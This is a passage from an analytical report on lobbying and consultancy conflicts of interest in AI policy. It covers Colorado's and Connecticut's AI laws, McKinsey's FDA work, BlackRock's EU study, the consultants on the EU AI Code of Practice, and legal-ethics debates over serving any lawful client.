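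"Amending" is also an imprecise label, since Google and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado both used it. Only one lobbyist registered on the bill until the end of June 2024 was recorded as supporting it, and she was on the staff of Consumer Reports, so the registrations show no firm working for both a supporter and an opponent.

The state tried four times to agree on a revision:

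| When | Who negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A task force of 26, including lobbyists and four lawmakers | A report with more disagreement than agreement |
| Spring 2025 | Rodriguez and the interest groups | He dropped his own bill when few participants backed it |
| August 2025 | Leading legislators, companies, unions and consumer groups | A tentative deal that collapsed overnight |
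| October 2025 to March 2026 | About 20 people appointed by the governor, with no lawmakers | A unanimous framework, which became law in May 2026 |

The August deal failed at the last step of brokerage, when negotiators have to win their allies' support. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that legislators had reached terms with consumer advocates and some technology companies on a Sunday, but the agreement was falling apart by Monday. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that the deal "fell short", according to the Alamosa Citizen. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies that disliked the liability clause. His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest when it was reduced to delaying the law. *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025) cites an Axios count of 150 lobbyists hired by the technology industry to work on the bill, in a legislature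 of 100 members.

That clause would have made the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them jointly liable for discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant has a valid claim for $100,000, and a court finds the developer 30% at fault and the employer 70%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the whole sum from the developer, which would then have to seek $70,000 from the employer. If each company paid only for its own share of the fault, the developer would owe $30,000. The difference matters most when the employer is bankrupt, because joint and several liability makes the developer, rather than the applicant, bear the missing $70,000.

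Polis changed the process that October. His new group had a professional facilitator, which the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had wanted, and only five members of the first task force. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) describes three blocs: AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025) reports that the group had no lobbyists. It had no hired lobbyists, but its members included the Chamber's president, Loren Furman, and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU, who had both registered to lobby on the 2024 law for their own organisations.

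The governor chose the members and told them in his letter to seek rules that encouraged innovation and matched national standards, so he was not an impartial convener. The facilitator's part in the outcome is unclear. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* instead names two members as go-betweens. Adam Burrows is a partner in a venture capital firm that works with dozens of companies, and Sam Gilman came from the Community Economic Defense Project, on the consumer side. Neither served both sides as clients. If Kydd is right about biased mediators, that may have helped, since each could expect his own allies to believe him when he told them what the other side would refuse.

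Burrows said liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours. The members worked through 11 drafts over six months, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). Unlike the first task force, they also had a deadline, because without a deal the 2024 law would take effect on 30 June 2026, which businesses dreaded. Consumer groups had reason to settle too, because the legislature had already delayed the law once and the White House was trying to block state AI rules altogether.

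The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* sets out the terms. Developers and users of AI would each be liable according to their own fault, and a developer would not be responsible if a customer used its system in an unintended way. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and companies would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. In return, people would learn when AI was helping to make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, they would get an explanation within 30 days, and could correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The compromise would remove the duties to assess risks and report discrimination to the attorney general.

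Members voted unanimously despite some disagreement. Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member also asked for "targeted revisions". Burrows was one of the few who accepted the text as it was. Titone told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the yes votes came with "many caveats". Members said they would try to stay united as the bill went through the legislature, which the negotiators of the August deal had not managed to do.

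Colorado legislators adopted the proposal "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, sponsored the bill, and the ACLU and the Colorado Chamber both testified for it. It passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) quotes Rodriguez as saying, "Everybody lost and everybody won." Representative Javier Mabrey voted yes but said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people.

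The new law is weaker than the old one, but that does not make it a case of dilution. Consumer and labour representatives attended the negotiations, knew what they were giving up and voted for the result. The old law had never taken effect, and the governor who would have had to defend it wanted it changed. A fairer criticism is that the group traded these protections away in closed meetings.

Colorado's narrower AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The bargaining has since moved to the attorney general's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and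 any duty to comply. Crenshaw, who is on the Chamber's own staff, also registered to support Virginia's privacy law in 2021 and to oppose Colorado's AI law in 2024. EPIC and two other advocacy groups called for stronger rules at the same stage of the rulemaking.

### Connecticut's governor changes his mind

Connecticut took about as long as Colorado, but the main obstacle there was Governor Ned Lamont. In 2025 the state Senate passed a bill by Maroney that would have required companies to disclose their use of AI. Lamont threatened to veto it because he feared it would harm the state's technology sector, and the House never took it up, as CT Mirror (2025) reported. It was the second year in a row that the legislature had declined to regulate businesses' use of AI.

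A year later Lamont signed a wider bill that also covers children's use of social media and training for workers. The Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) credits it jointly to Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong. Official announcements seldom credit lobbyists, so some may have been involved. But the veto threat gave Maroney a clear reason to bargain directly with the governor, and neither needed a hired go-between to learn what the other wanted.

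The law's AI provisions are modest. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write that employers must disclose their use of AI in decisions about workers but need not assess its risks or set up internal controls. The law does not mention "algorithmic discrimination", the central idea of Colorado's 2024 law. Its first provisions took effect on 1 October 2026, and the employment rules will apply to systems deployed from October 2027.

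Lamont's objections and pressure from Washington help explain why Connecticut's 2026 law asks for so little. Workday's early model bill does not, since it included impact assessments, which the law leaves out, but it may have influenced how legislators first framed the subject. The Trump administration had threatened to withhold federal money from states with strict AI laws. After that threat, Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate on the multistate group's steering committee, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* that states might now aim for narrower laws on transparency and disclosure. Connecticut and Colorado both ended up with laws built mainly on disclosure, although they negotiated them in very different ways.

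## Consultants who advise both the regulator and the regulated

A government agency that is short of staff or expertise may pay a consultancy to study a market, reorganise a department or run a public consultation. Consultancies that know an industry well have usually learned about it by working for the companies in it, so the agency may rely on a firm that also earns money from the businesses the agency regulates.

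Lawyers' conflict rules seldom apply to this work. The main limits are the conflict rules in government contracts and whatever safeguards the consultancy adopts for itself.

### How consultancies defend working for both sides

The most concrete safeguard is an internal barrier between the team that works for the government and the teams that work for companies. A large consultancy usually has enough people to keep these teams separate, and its compliance staff or outside auditors may test the barrier from time to time.

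An information barrier limits what a firm's consultants can see, but it doesn't change the firm's financial interests. Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million a year from an AI developer and $300,000 from the agency that supervises the developer, and its partners share the profits. Even if the partner who runs the agency's project has never seen the developer's files, she knows that the developer is a client and that her income depends partly on keeping its business, which gives her a reason to favour it.

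Consultancies also promise each client confidentiality. This protects a company that has told its consultants about a failed product test, but it can keep a government agency from learning about a conflict of interest. If the consultancy will not discuss its other clients, the agency has to trust the consultancy's judgment about whether any of them create a conflict.

The remaining defence is that consultants provide analysis and leave advocacy to lobbyists. This is partly right, because a consultant who counts how many companies test their models has less room to favour anyone than one who recommends how much testing the law should require. But analysis also involves choices that can favour someone. The consultant has to decide which companies to count, or which few of 300 comments on a draft rule to include in a summary.

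### McKinsey, the FDA and the opioid makers

The consulting firm McKinsey & Company worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and monitors their safety, while working for opioid manufacturers. One was Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin. The fullest account is *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. The staff found that McKinsey completed 76 contracts with the FDA between 2008 and 2022, for which it received $140 million, according to CBS News. McKinsey completed 75 contracts with Purdue or its affiliates between 2004 and 2019.

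These totals alone do not show that McKinsey's safeguards failed, since different people could have done the work. But the committee's staff identified 22 consultants who worked for the FDA and for major opioid makers at the same time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *McKinsey's opioid consulting posed conflict of interest, report alleges*. Keeping teams separate cannot protect a client when the same consultant works on both.

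According to the committee's hearing notice, *McKinsey & Company's Conduct and Conflicts* (2022), the staff also concluded that McKinsey had not told the FDA about these conflicts, apparently in breach of its contracts. If so, the agency could not have responded to the conflicts by asking for other consultants or treating the firm's advice with more caution.

Another allegation was that consultants used their FDA connections to win more work from drug makers. That could harm the agency even if the consultants gave it only good advice. A drug maker that knows how the FDA organises its reviews, and which officials matter, has an advantage over the public and over competitors that hired other consultants.

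McKinsey replied the same day with its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), which said that the firm reviews actual and potential conflicts of interest and turns down work if it cannot deal with them. The firm described its FDA work as administrative and operational, covering the agency's structure, processes and technology. It denied advising on regulatory decisions or specific medicines.

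McKinsey's reply weakens the suggestion that Purdue's consultants were deciding which opioids the FDA should approve. It does not address the 22 shared consultants. The line between operations and regulation is also less clear than McKinsey implied, because an agency's processes and technology affect how quickly it notices that a drug is harming people. Still, the overlap is much better documented than its effect. Showing that it changed FDA policy would require connecting specific McKinsey advice to a decision the agency would otherwise have made differently.

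The FDA cut ties with McKinsey a month after the report, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end the Justice Department's criminal and civil investigations of its work for Purdue. The criminal case mainly concerned its advice on selling more OxyContin, and prosecutors agreed to defer it for five years if the firm met certain conditions. They also charged a former senior partner with obstruction of justice for destroying records, and he later pleaded guilty.

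The civil part of the settlement included the allegation that McKinsey had hidden its conflicts from the FDA, but no court ruled on it. Most of the $650 million related to harm from opioid sales. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the FDA lost by sharing its consultants.

### BlackRock's study of banking rules

In 2019 the European Commission invited bids for a study on how banks and their supervisors should deal with environmental, social and governance risks. For example, a new climate law could reduce the value of a bank's assets. The Commission received nine offers and chose BlackRock Investment Management, part of the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock had large investments in both banks and fossil-fuel companies, and new rules could affect either.

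Members of the European Parliament and a civil-society group complained to the European Ombudsman (2020), who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission defended its choice of BlackRock for the study by telling the Ombudsman that the company invested other people's money and that its portfolio was broad enough to include renewable energy as well as coal. It also said that the study was largely technical and would be one of many on the subject, and that BlackRock would have "very little discretion" over how to present its findings and would not advise on future policy.

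That last point is hard to reconcile with the contract, which tasked BlackRock with identifying "appropriate instruments and strategies" for expanding the market in sustainable finance. The company also had to take account of the work of 12 organisations, including two it belonged to.

BlackRock's bid described a barrier between the advisory unit that would write the study and the rest of the business. The Commission counted this in its favour because no other bidder had explained in such detail how it would prevent conflicts of interest. But BlackRock was the only large investment manager among the nine bidders, so the others may have had fewer potential conflicts to address.

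The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was not persuaded that the barrier was enough. Even if it stopped documents from reaching the investment managers, the advisers would still know what BlackRock wanted from regulators, and staff might move between the two sides. The complainants had also found a contract between BlackRock and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York under which some senior executives could "sit atop" the barrier, with access to information from both sides. The complainants did not show that these executives had access to the Commission's study.

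BlackRock offered to do the work for €280,000, about half of the Commission's estimate of €550,000. O'Reilly thought this should have prompted questions about the company's motives, since it might have wanted influence and inside knowledge more than the fee. Commission officials answered that it was not their job to speculate about motives, and that BlackRock's offer would have won even at a much higher price, as the European Ombudsman (2020) recorded after a meeting that July. If they were right, the discount did not decide the contest, but it could still suggest what BlackRock hoped to gain.

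O'Reilly considered it legitimate for a consultancy to seek a public contract in the hope that a good study would improve its reputation and bring in more work. But a company that invests in the market under study also has an interest in what the study recommends. She concluded that the Commission should have examined the risk this creates much more closely.

However, she did not find maladministration, because she thought the EU's rules on conflicts were too vague to blame the officials who had applied them. Her inquiry concerned the award of the contract, so it provides no evidence about whether BlackRock slanted the study.

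### How governments judge a contractor's conflict

The EU's Financial Regulation sets the conditions for contracts paid from the EU budget. Under the 2018 version, which applied to BlackRock, officials had to verify that a bidder had no conflicts that might "negatively affect the performance of the contract". The regulation used "conflict of interests" mostly for officials and others who manage EU money. For companies it used "professional conflicting interest", and gave the example of an auditor checking accounts it had already certified.

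A consultancy with clients in the industry is a harder case than the auditor, because the consultancy is not checking its own work. EU courts also allow the Commission to exclude a bidder only when the risk of a conflict of interest is real rather than hypothetical and no milder remedy would protect fair competition between bidders. An official who rejects the best offer because the bidder has clients in the industry may have to defend that decision in court, so accepting the offer carries less legal risk for the official.

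O'Reilly suggested clearer guidance and a possible change in the law. The Commission replied in April 2021 that it was considering amendments to the regulation, according to Agence Europe. It rewrote its internal guidance in August 2022, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023). The new guidance defines professional conflicting interests and explains when to reject a bidder because of them. Officials may ask some bidders for more information than others, and must judge whether a proposed safeguard, such as an internal barrier, is good enough.

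The 2023 decision arose from another disputed contract. In February 2022, before the new guidance, the Commission had hired a competition consultancy to check whether its predictions in past merger cases had come true. The consultancy had also helped large companies prepare requests for merger approval. The Commission at first defended the contract, saying it had put safeguards in place. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission ended the contract because people might see the study as biased. The appearance of bias is a lower standard than the one for rejecting a bidder, which requires a real risk to the work. The Ombudsman then closed the inquiry without deciding whether the Commission had been wrong to award the contract.

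The EU adopted a revised Financial Regulation in September 2024. The Commission's proposal had included an explicit power to reject bidders with professional conflicting interests, and a duty on bidders to declare that they had none.

Declarations of interest help only if someone checks them. In a dispute over a tobacco-control contract, the tobacco industry complained that one consortium member, the European Network for Smoking Prevention, had an interest in preventing smoking. The Commission said its evaluators had read the bidders' declarations and staff CVs, and had looked at earlier work and each consortium member's planned role, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns*. The Ombudsman accepted the Commission's assessment. Industry and campaigners can therefore use conflict-of-interest rules against each other. An AI developer could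 object in the same way if the Commission hired a safety group to study frontier models.

Complaints have continued under the new regulation. In July 2026 Transparency International EU and four other groups questioned the Commission's contracts with the consultancy Guidehouse, according to *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Guidehouse had studied how the EU should design an auction for imported hydrogen, and at the same time had worked with an alliance of gas-storage operators and fossil-fuel companies that promotes hydrogen storage. The groups called this a potential conflict of interest and asked how the Commission had checked for it.

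American federal contracts have a separate set of rules on "organizational conflicts of interest". The contracting official must look for possible conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or reduce any significant ones before awarding the contract. These conflicts come in three main kinds. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department might hire a consultancy to help it license the outside bodies that verify AI developers' work.

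- **Biased ground rules:** the consultancy drafts the licensing criteria and then applies for a licence itself.
- **Unequal access to information:** it reads other companies' confidential applications and uses them to win a later contract.
- **Impaired objectivity:** it assesses an applicant that is also its client.

McKinsey's work for the FDA mainly raised the problem of impaired objectivity. An internal barrier can solve the problem of unequal access by keeping documents from the people who could exploit them. But the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, has long treated such barriers as almost irrelevant to impaired objectivity, because the firm's interest is the same on both sides of the barrier. O'Reilly took much the same view of BlackRock's barrier.

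A more effective remedy is to give the sensitive task to a subcontractor with no stake in the result, or to make the consultancy drop one of the clients. The head of an agency can waive the rules if applying them would not serve the government's interest. The agency might do this when only one firm has the necessary expertise, which could easily happen with frontier AI.

Procurement lawyers had complained about the American rules for years. Tillipman (2022), who teaches government procurement law, told the House committee at its McKinsey hearing that the rules needed updating and clarifying. Congress ordered an update in December 2022, and the government proposed new rules in January 2025.

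### Who did what on the EU's Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The duties are broad, so the Act provided for a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how companies could meet them. Providers that sign the Code have a simpler way to show that they comply.

*EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in July 2024 that outside consultants would manage the drafting of the codes. The Commission's AI Office gave the contract to a group led by Wavestone, a French consultancy. Its partners were Intellera, an Italian consultancy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

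In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, not the consultants, to draft the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The best account of the consultants' work is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published in April 2025. Insiders told the two groups that the consultants handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting.

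These tasks could affect what the experts heard. Most participants could not speak freely in meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where others could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Some insiders said officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. Hundreds of organisations sent comments on tight deadlines, so the experts may also have relied on summaries for much of what they knew about participants' views.

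The experts who chaired the working groups also held separate workshops for the companies that make the models. US companies made up nearly half of those on the reported guest list. Civil-society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Google nonetheless complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other participants did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have more access to the people writing the text.

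### The consultants' ties to AI companies

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone had business ties to providers of general-purpose models. Earlier press reports had said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no such providers as clients. In 2023 Wavestone announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while working on the Code. Wavestone had also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.

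Both accounts may be accurate. A client pays a consultancy for its services, while a partner such as Microsoft may bring it paying customers. Either relationship can give the consultancy a reason to keep a company happy, so a conflict check that covers only clients could miss a conflict created by a partnership.

Accenture, a much larger consultancy, bought Intellera in April 2024 and at the start of 2025 called itself "a key partner" of technology companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year before tax, so together the five would have paid €75,000 to €150,000 a year. Members could join policy task forces and contribute to decisions about research priorities.

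These interests do not clearly favour either lighter or heavier regulation. A consultancy that helps businesses install Copilot might want lighter duties for Microsoft, while one that sells advice on complying with the AI Act might gain more from a long, complicated code. Wavestone did both, and its partners had mixed interests too. CEPS, for instance, has corporate members but could lose influence if officials came to regard it as their mouthpiece.

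Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, thought that the ties could compromise the consultants but were not automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or made its own checks. The Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflicts of interest, and the 2022 framework contract required the consortium to prevent them. The three organisations' declarations are not public.

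Wavestone declined to describe its work to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. The customer was the Commission, so the firm was withholding information about public business. Intellera and CEPS did not reply. In its *Business Ethics Charter* (2026), Wavestone has since promised to fight conflicts of interest and maintain transparent relationships, but such general commitments are little evidence of how it handled a particular contract.

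### The complaint and the Commission's answer

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected both firms, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission had ruled out "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance" in its tender documents.

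The complaint about the consultants on the Code was in some ways weaker than the one about BlackRock, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, while the consultants supported experts who had no stake in their business. It was stronger in another respect. The Commission had since given its officials clearer instructions on how to check for conflicts of interest, so a careless check would be harder to excuse in 2024 than in 2020.

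When the groups published their investigation in April, the Commission had not answered their questions about the consultants. They were still waiting in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same chance to engage, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. He was answering the charge that developers had better access, and his answer did not explain how the Commission had assessed the consultants' ties.

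How the Ombudsman dealt with the complaint is unclear. A separate inquiry into the Code did not concern the consultants. Anjinho opened it in February 2026, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, to examine whether the Code wrongly exempted providers from keeping some data on energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

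### Three provisions from draft to final text

The two groups compared the second draft of the Code, from December 2024, with the third, from March 2025, and found that many duties had become weaker. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Three provisions show how the wording changed:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | One of several other risks for possible consideration | Not among the four risks that providers must always assess |
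| Training data from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No equivalent duty |
| Copyright-infringing use and output | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms |

The final text of the Code sets four compulsory risks for the most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers of those models must also look for other systemic risks, including discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. But a provider can now decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, which the second draft would not have allowed.

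Of the three provisions, the duty to check other people's datasets was weakened and then removed, while the rule on infringing output became firmer again after the third draft. Anyone who argues that someone steadily diluted the Code would have to explain that reversal.

Developers' own lobbying, rather than the consultants, could explain how the Code treats discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked EU governments, in identical wording, to make discrimination risk optional. They also objected to the copyright measures, arguing that the Code would make them prove their compliance. Developers could raise the same points in their own workshops with the experts. By the end of the process, they also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

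The drafters had another reason to listen, because a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had expressed doubts. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen had also promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In the end Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

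The US government's letter against the Code became public at the end of April, too late to explain the third draft, though it could have influenced the final version. Pressure also came from the other direction in March, when members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

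No public evidence connects any of the three changes to Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS. Their business ties already existed when the experts wrote the stricter second draft, so the ties alone cannot explain why the third was weaker. The consultants could still have influenced the third draft if they summarised the comments on the second in a way that favoured developers. For example, if 120 organisations had asked to keep discrimination on the compulsory list and 15 had asked to remove it, a summary that called participants "divided" would have been true, but it could have made the removal look much less controversial than it was.

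A researcher could test this by comparing the original comments with the summaries, and both with the next draft. If the summaries left out publishers' objections more often than developers', and the experts had not read the originals, that would be good evidence of influence. EU law gives the public a right to request documents the Commission holds, which might include the summaries. But the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making, and the comments may contain companies' confidential information.

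## Whether client neutrality should be limited, and by what means

A government agency can reject a consultancy because of its other clients, and a company or campaign group can reject a lobbyist for the same reason. Lobbyists' standard answer is that serving a client does not mean endorsing it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over that answer since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to lawyers in court.

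### The case for serving any lawful client

Legal philosophers call the traditional view of a lawyer's role the "standard conception". *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017) divides it into three principles. Partisanship means pursuing the client's lawful interests zealously. Neutrality means not judging whether those interests are morally good. Non-accountability means nobody may morally blame the lawyer for what she helped the client do.

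Stephen Pepper defended this view in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986), mainly by appealing to people's autonomy. The law exists partly so that people can run their own lives, for example by forming a company or challenging an official decision, but most people cannot use it without a lawyer. If lawyers refused lawful help whenever they disapproved, people could do only what lawyers approved of, and some would lose what Pepper called first-class citizenship.

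Wendel, in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (2006), relies more on the purpose of the legal system. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a baseball player who asks for a fourth strike. The player may have a good argument for changing the game, but he cannot have the extra strike while everyone else plays by the old rules. Wendel thinks lawyers are in a similar position. The legal system lets people who disagree deeply about morality settle their disputes peacefully, and it would work badly if every lawyer reopened the moral argument before accepting a client. He would still leave lawyers a little discretion, because a profession that allowed none might attract only morally insensitive people.

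Neutrality is also supposed to protect unpopular clients, such as a group that fears human extinction from AI or a company that wants no AI rules. But it doesn't require an American lawyer to take them. She can turn down almost anyone unless a court appoints her, and she can withdraw if a client insists on something she finds repugnant. English barristers follow a stricter "cab-rank" rule, which requires them to accept clients in the order they arrive, like taxis in a queue. That rule has exceptions for barristers who are too busy and clients who cannot pay. For a small AI safety group, a lobbyist's fee may be a bigger obstacle than her disapproval.

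### Luban's and Simon's replies

David Luban answered Pepper in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). The title refers to a Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban argued that the law is only one restraint on people. Many bad plans fail because nobody will help with them, and he saw no reason why lawyers should give up the ordinary freedom to refuse. He also argued that Pepper's appeal to equality undermines Pepper's own position, since people who cannot pay a lawyer are also denied first-class citizenship.

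Luban and Wendel use the Dalkon Shield case to show that the autonomy argument leaves out the harm lawyers do to other people. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused infections that left thousands of women infertile. When women sued, the company's lawyers asked them humiliating questions about sex and hygiene, and many dropped their cases. The lawyers could say that they were defending their client's autonomy, but they still did it by humiliating injured people.

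The client in that case was a corporation, which has no human dignity to protect, so Luban and Wendel consider the autonomy argument weak for organisations. This matters a great deal for AI policy, where nearly all the clients are organisations. The objection applies to safety groups as well as to developers, although a group with members can at least say it speaks for people who chose to join. Luban once used similar reasoning to propose abolishing the confidentiality of organisations' conversations with their lawyers, an idea he later said nobody had bothered to criticise.

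In *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering*, William Simon (1988) proposes that lawyers use judgment instead of neutrality when choosing clients. Under his approach, a lawyer should compare the merits of prospective clients' claims with those of their opponents and of other people who need her help. She should also consider how reliably the usual procedure will resolve the dispute.

In a 1999 lecture, printed in Simon, Taylor and colleagues' *William H. Simon* (2000), Simon imagined an old schoolmate, Clyde, asking you to drive for a bank robbery. When you refuse, Clyde calls you paternalistic, asks who you are to impose your values, and complains that you always side with the rich. Lawyers use the same arguments to defend their work. Simon answers that Clyde is asking only for freedom, while lawyers protect people's rights, which are designed to leave others a fair share of freedom too.

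A lobbyist has more trouble using that answer. A developer that wants Congress to override state AI laws has a right to ask for this, but no right to get it. Simon's alternative, that lawyers should "do justice", is also harder to apply to lobbying. By justice he means roughly legal merit, and existing law gives little guidance on whether Congress should override state laws. A lobbyist who tried to do justice on that question would probably end up following her own politics, which is what defenders of neutrality fear.

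### From the courtroom to Congress

Another defence of neutral advocacy is that a fair procedure corrects for one-sided arguments. *The Law and Ethics of K Street* (Ostas, 2007) lists what makes a court fair: an advocate for each side, an impartial judge, rules of evidence, a written record and a right of appeal. Judges and juries may not hear one side in private. But lobbyists often meet officials privately, with no opponent present and no record, and the official may already favour one side.

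Luban and Wendel think that, even in court, the defence of neutrality works better for arguments about law than for arguments about facts, because an advocate may have to hide facts that hurt her client. They point out that no sane person would choose between two jobs by hiring an advocate for each and letting them suppress inconvenient facts. By the same reasoning, the defence is weaker when lawmakers want to know what an AI safety test costs, because that is a factual question.

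Thomas Susman, a lawyer-lobbyist whom Ostas quotes, thinks the division of labour works anyway. He says it is Congress's job, not his, to decide whether a river should provide cheap electricity for the poor or stay unspoiled. Ostas partly agrees. He thinks that in loud public disputes, such as those over Alaskan oil or stem-cell research, a lobbyist may argue one side and leave Congress to weigh the competing interests.

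Ostas's other example is a trade association of morticians that wants stricter licensing rules, mainly to keep out competitors. The press isn't interested, legislative staff know little about the subject, and nobody lobbies against the morticians. Ostas argues that in this case their lobbyist has to consider the public interest herself, because the law she wants will be imposed on others by force. Thomas Reese, a Jesuit political scientist and former lobbyist, makes a similar point in Nadler and Schulman's *Lobbying Ethics*. He argues that lawmakers have a duty to consult people who aren't represented, because lobbyists often speak for powerful interests while nobody speaks for the public.

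AI disputes include both prominent and obscure issues. Preemption is now as public as stem-cell research was, and a lobbyist on either side can expect opposition. A definition or start date in a preemption bill may get no more attention than the morticians did.

Ostas's defence of one-sided advocacy assumes that someone else is arguing the other side with full force. If a developer and its critics hire the same firm, that assumption may be false, even though both sides appear in the lobbying records.

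Pepper's argument also doesn't justify serving adverse clients at the same time. It supports working for a client whose aims the lobbyist dislikes, but a client whose lobbyist holds back is not getting the help that Pepper thinks people need. The standard conception requires partisanship as well as neutrality, so someone can fully accept client neutrality and still want strict limits on serving adverse clients.

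### Telling clients about each other

Five remedies are available, and the firm with the conflict does not always bear the cost.

| Remedy | Main harm it addresses | Who bears most of the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Conflicts that a client does not know about | Lobbyists who lose business | Fewer shared tobacco lobbyists in states with notice laws |
| Ban on adverse clients | Conflicts that clients know about but cannot police | Clients that firms drop | Very little on results |
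| Exclusive contract | Work for a client's named opponents | The client, and opponents who lose a possible firm | None from AI lobbying |
| In-house staff | Pressure from other clients | The client | Mixed |
| Public pressure | A respectable client's indirect support for its opponent's lobbyist | Whichever client loses the firm | Few named cases |

The mildest remedy is to notify clients of conflicts. A client that knows of a conflict can leave, ask for a different lobbyist or withhold confidential information. In states whose laws require notice, health groups hired far fewer lobbyists who also represented tobacco companies, although the laws may not have caused the whole difference.

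Notice is also the easiest remedy to defend in an American court. Lobbying is protected speech, so Ostas expects judges to examine most limits on it closely. But the Supreme Court upheld an early disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss*, reasoning that disclosure collects information without prohibiting speech.

Notice can fail if the lobbyist is dishonest or keeps poor records. F Minus, a group that campaigns against lobbyists with fossil-fuel clients, audited a Maryland firm that worked for both Johns Hopkins University and the American Petroleum Institute. It found that incomplete and inaccurate filings had concealed two occasions when the firm opposed a climate bill that the university supported. If federal LD-2 reports listed each client's position on each bill, clients, their opponents and the press could check for such conflicts themselves.

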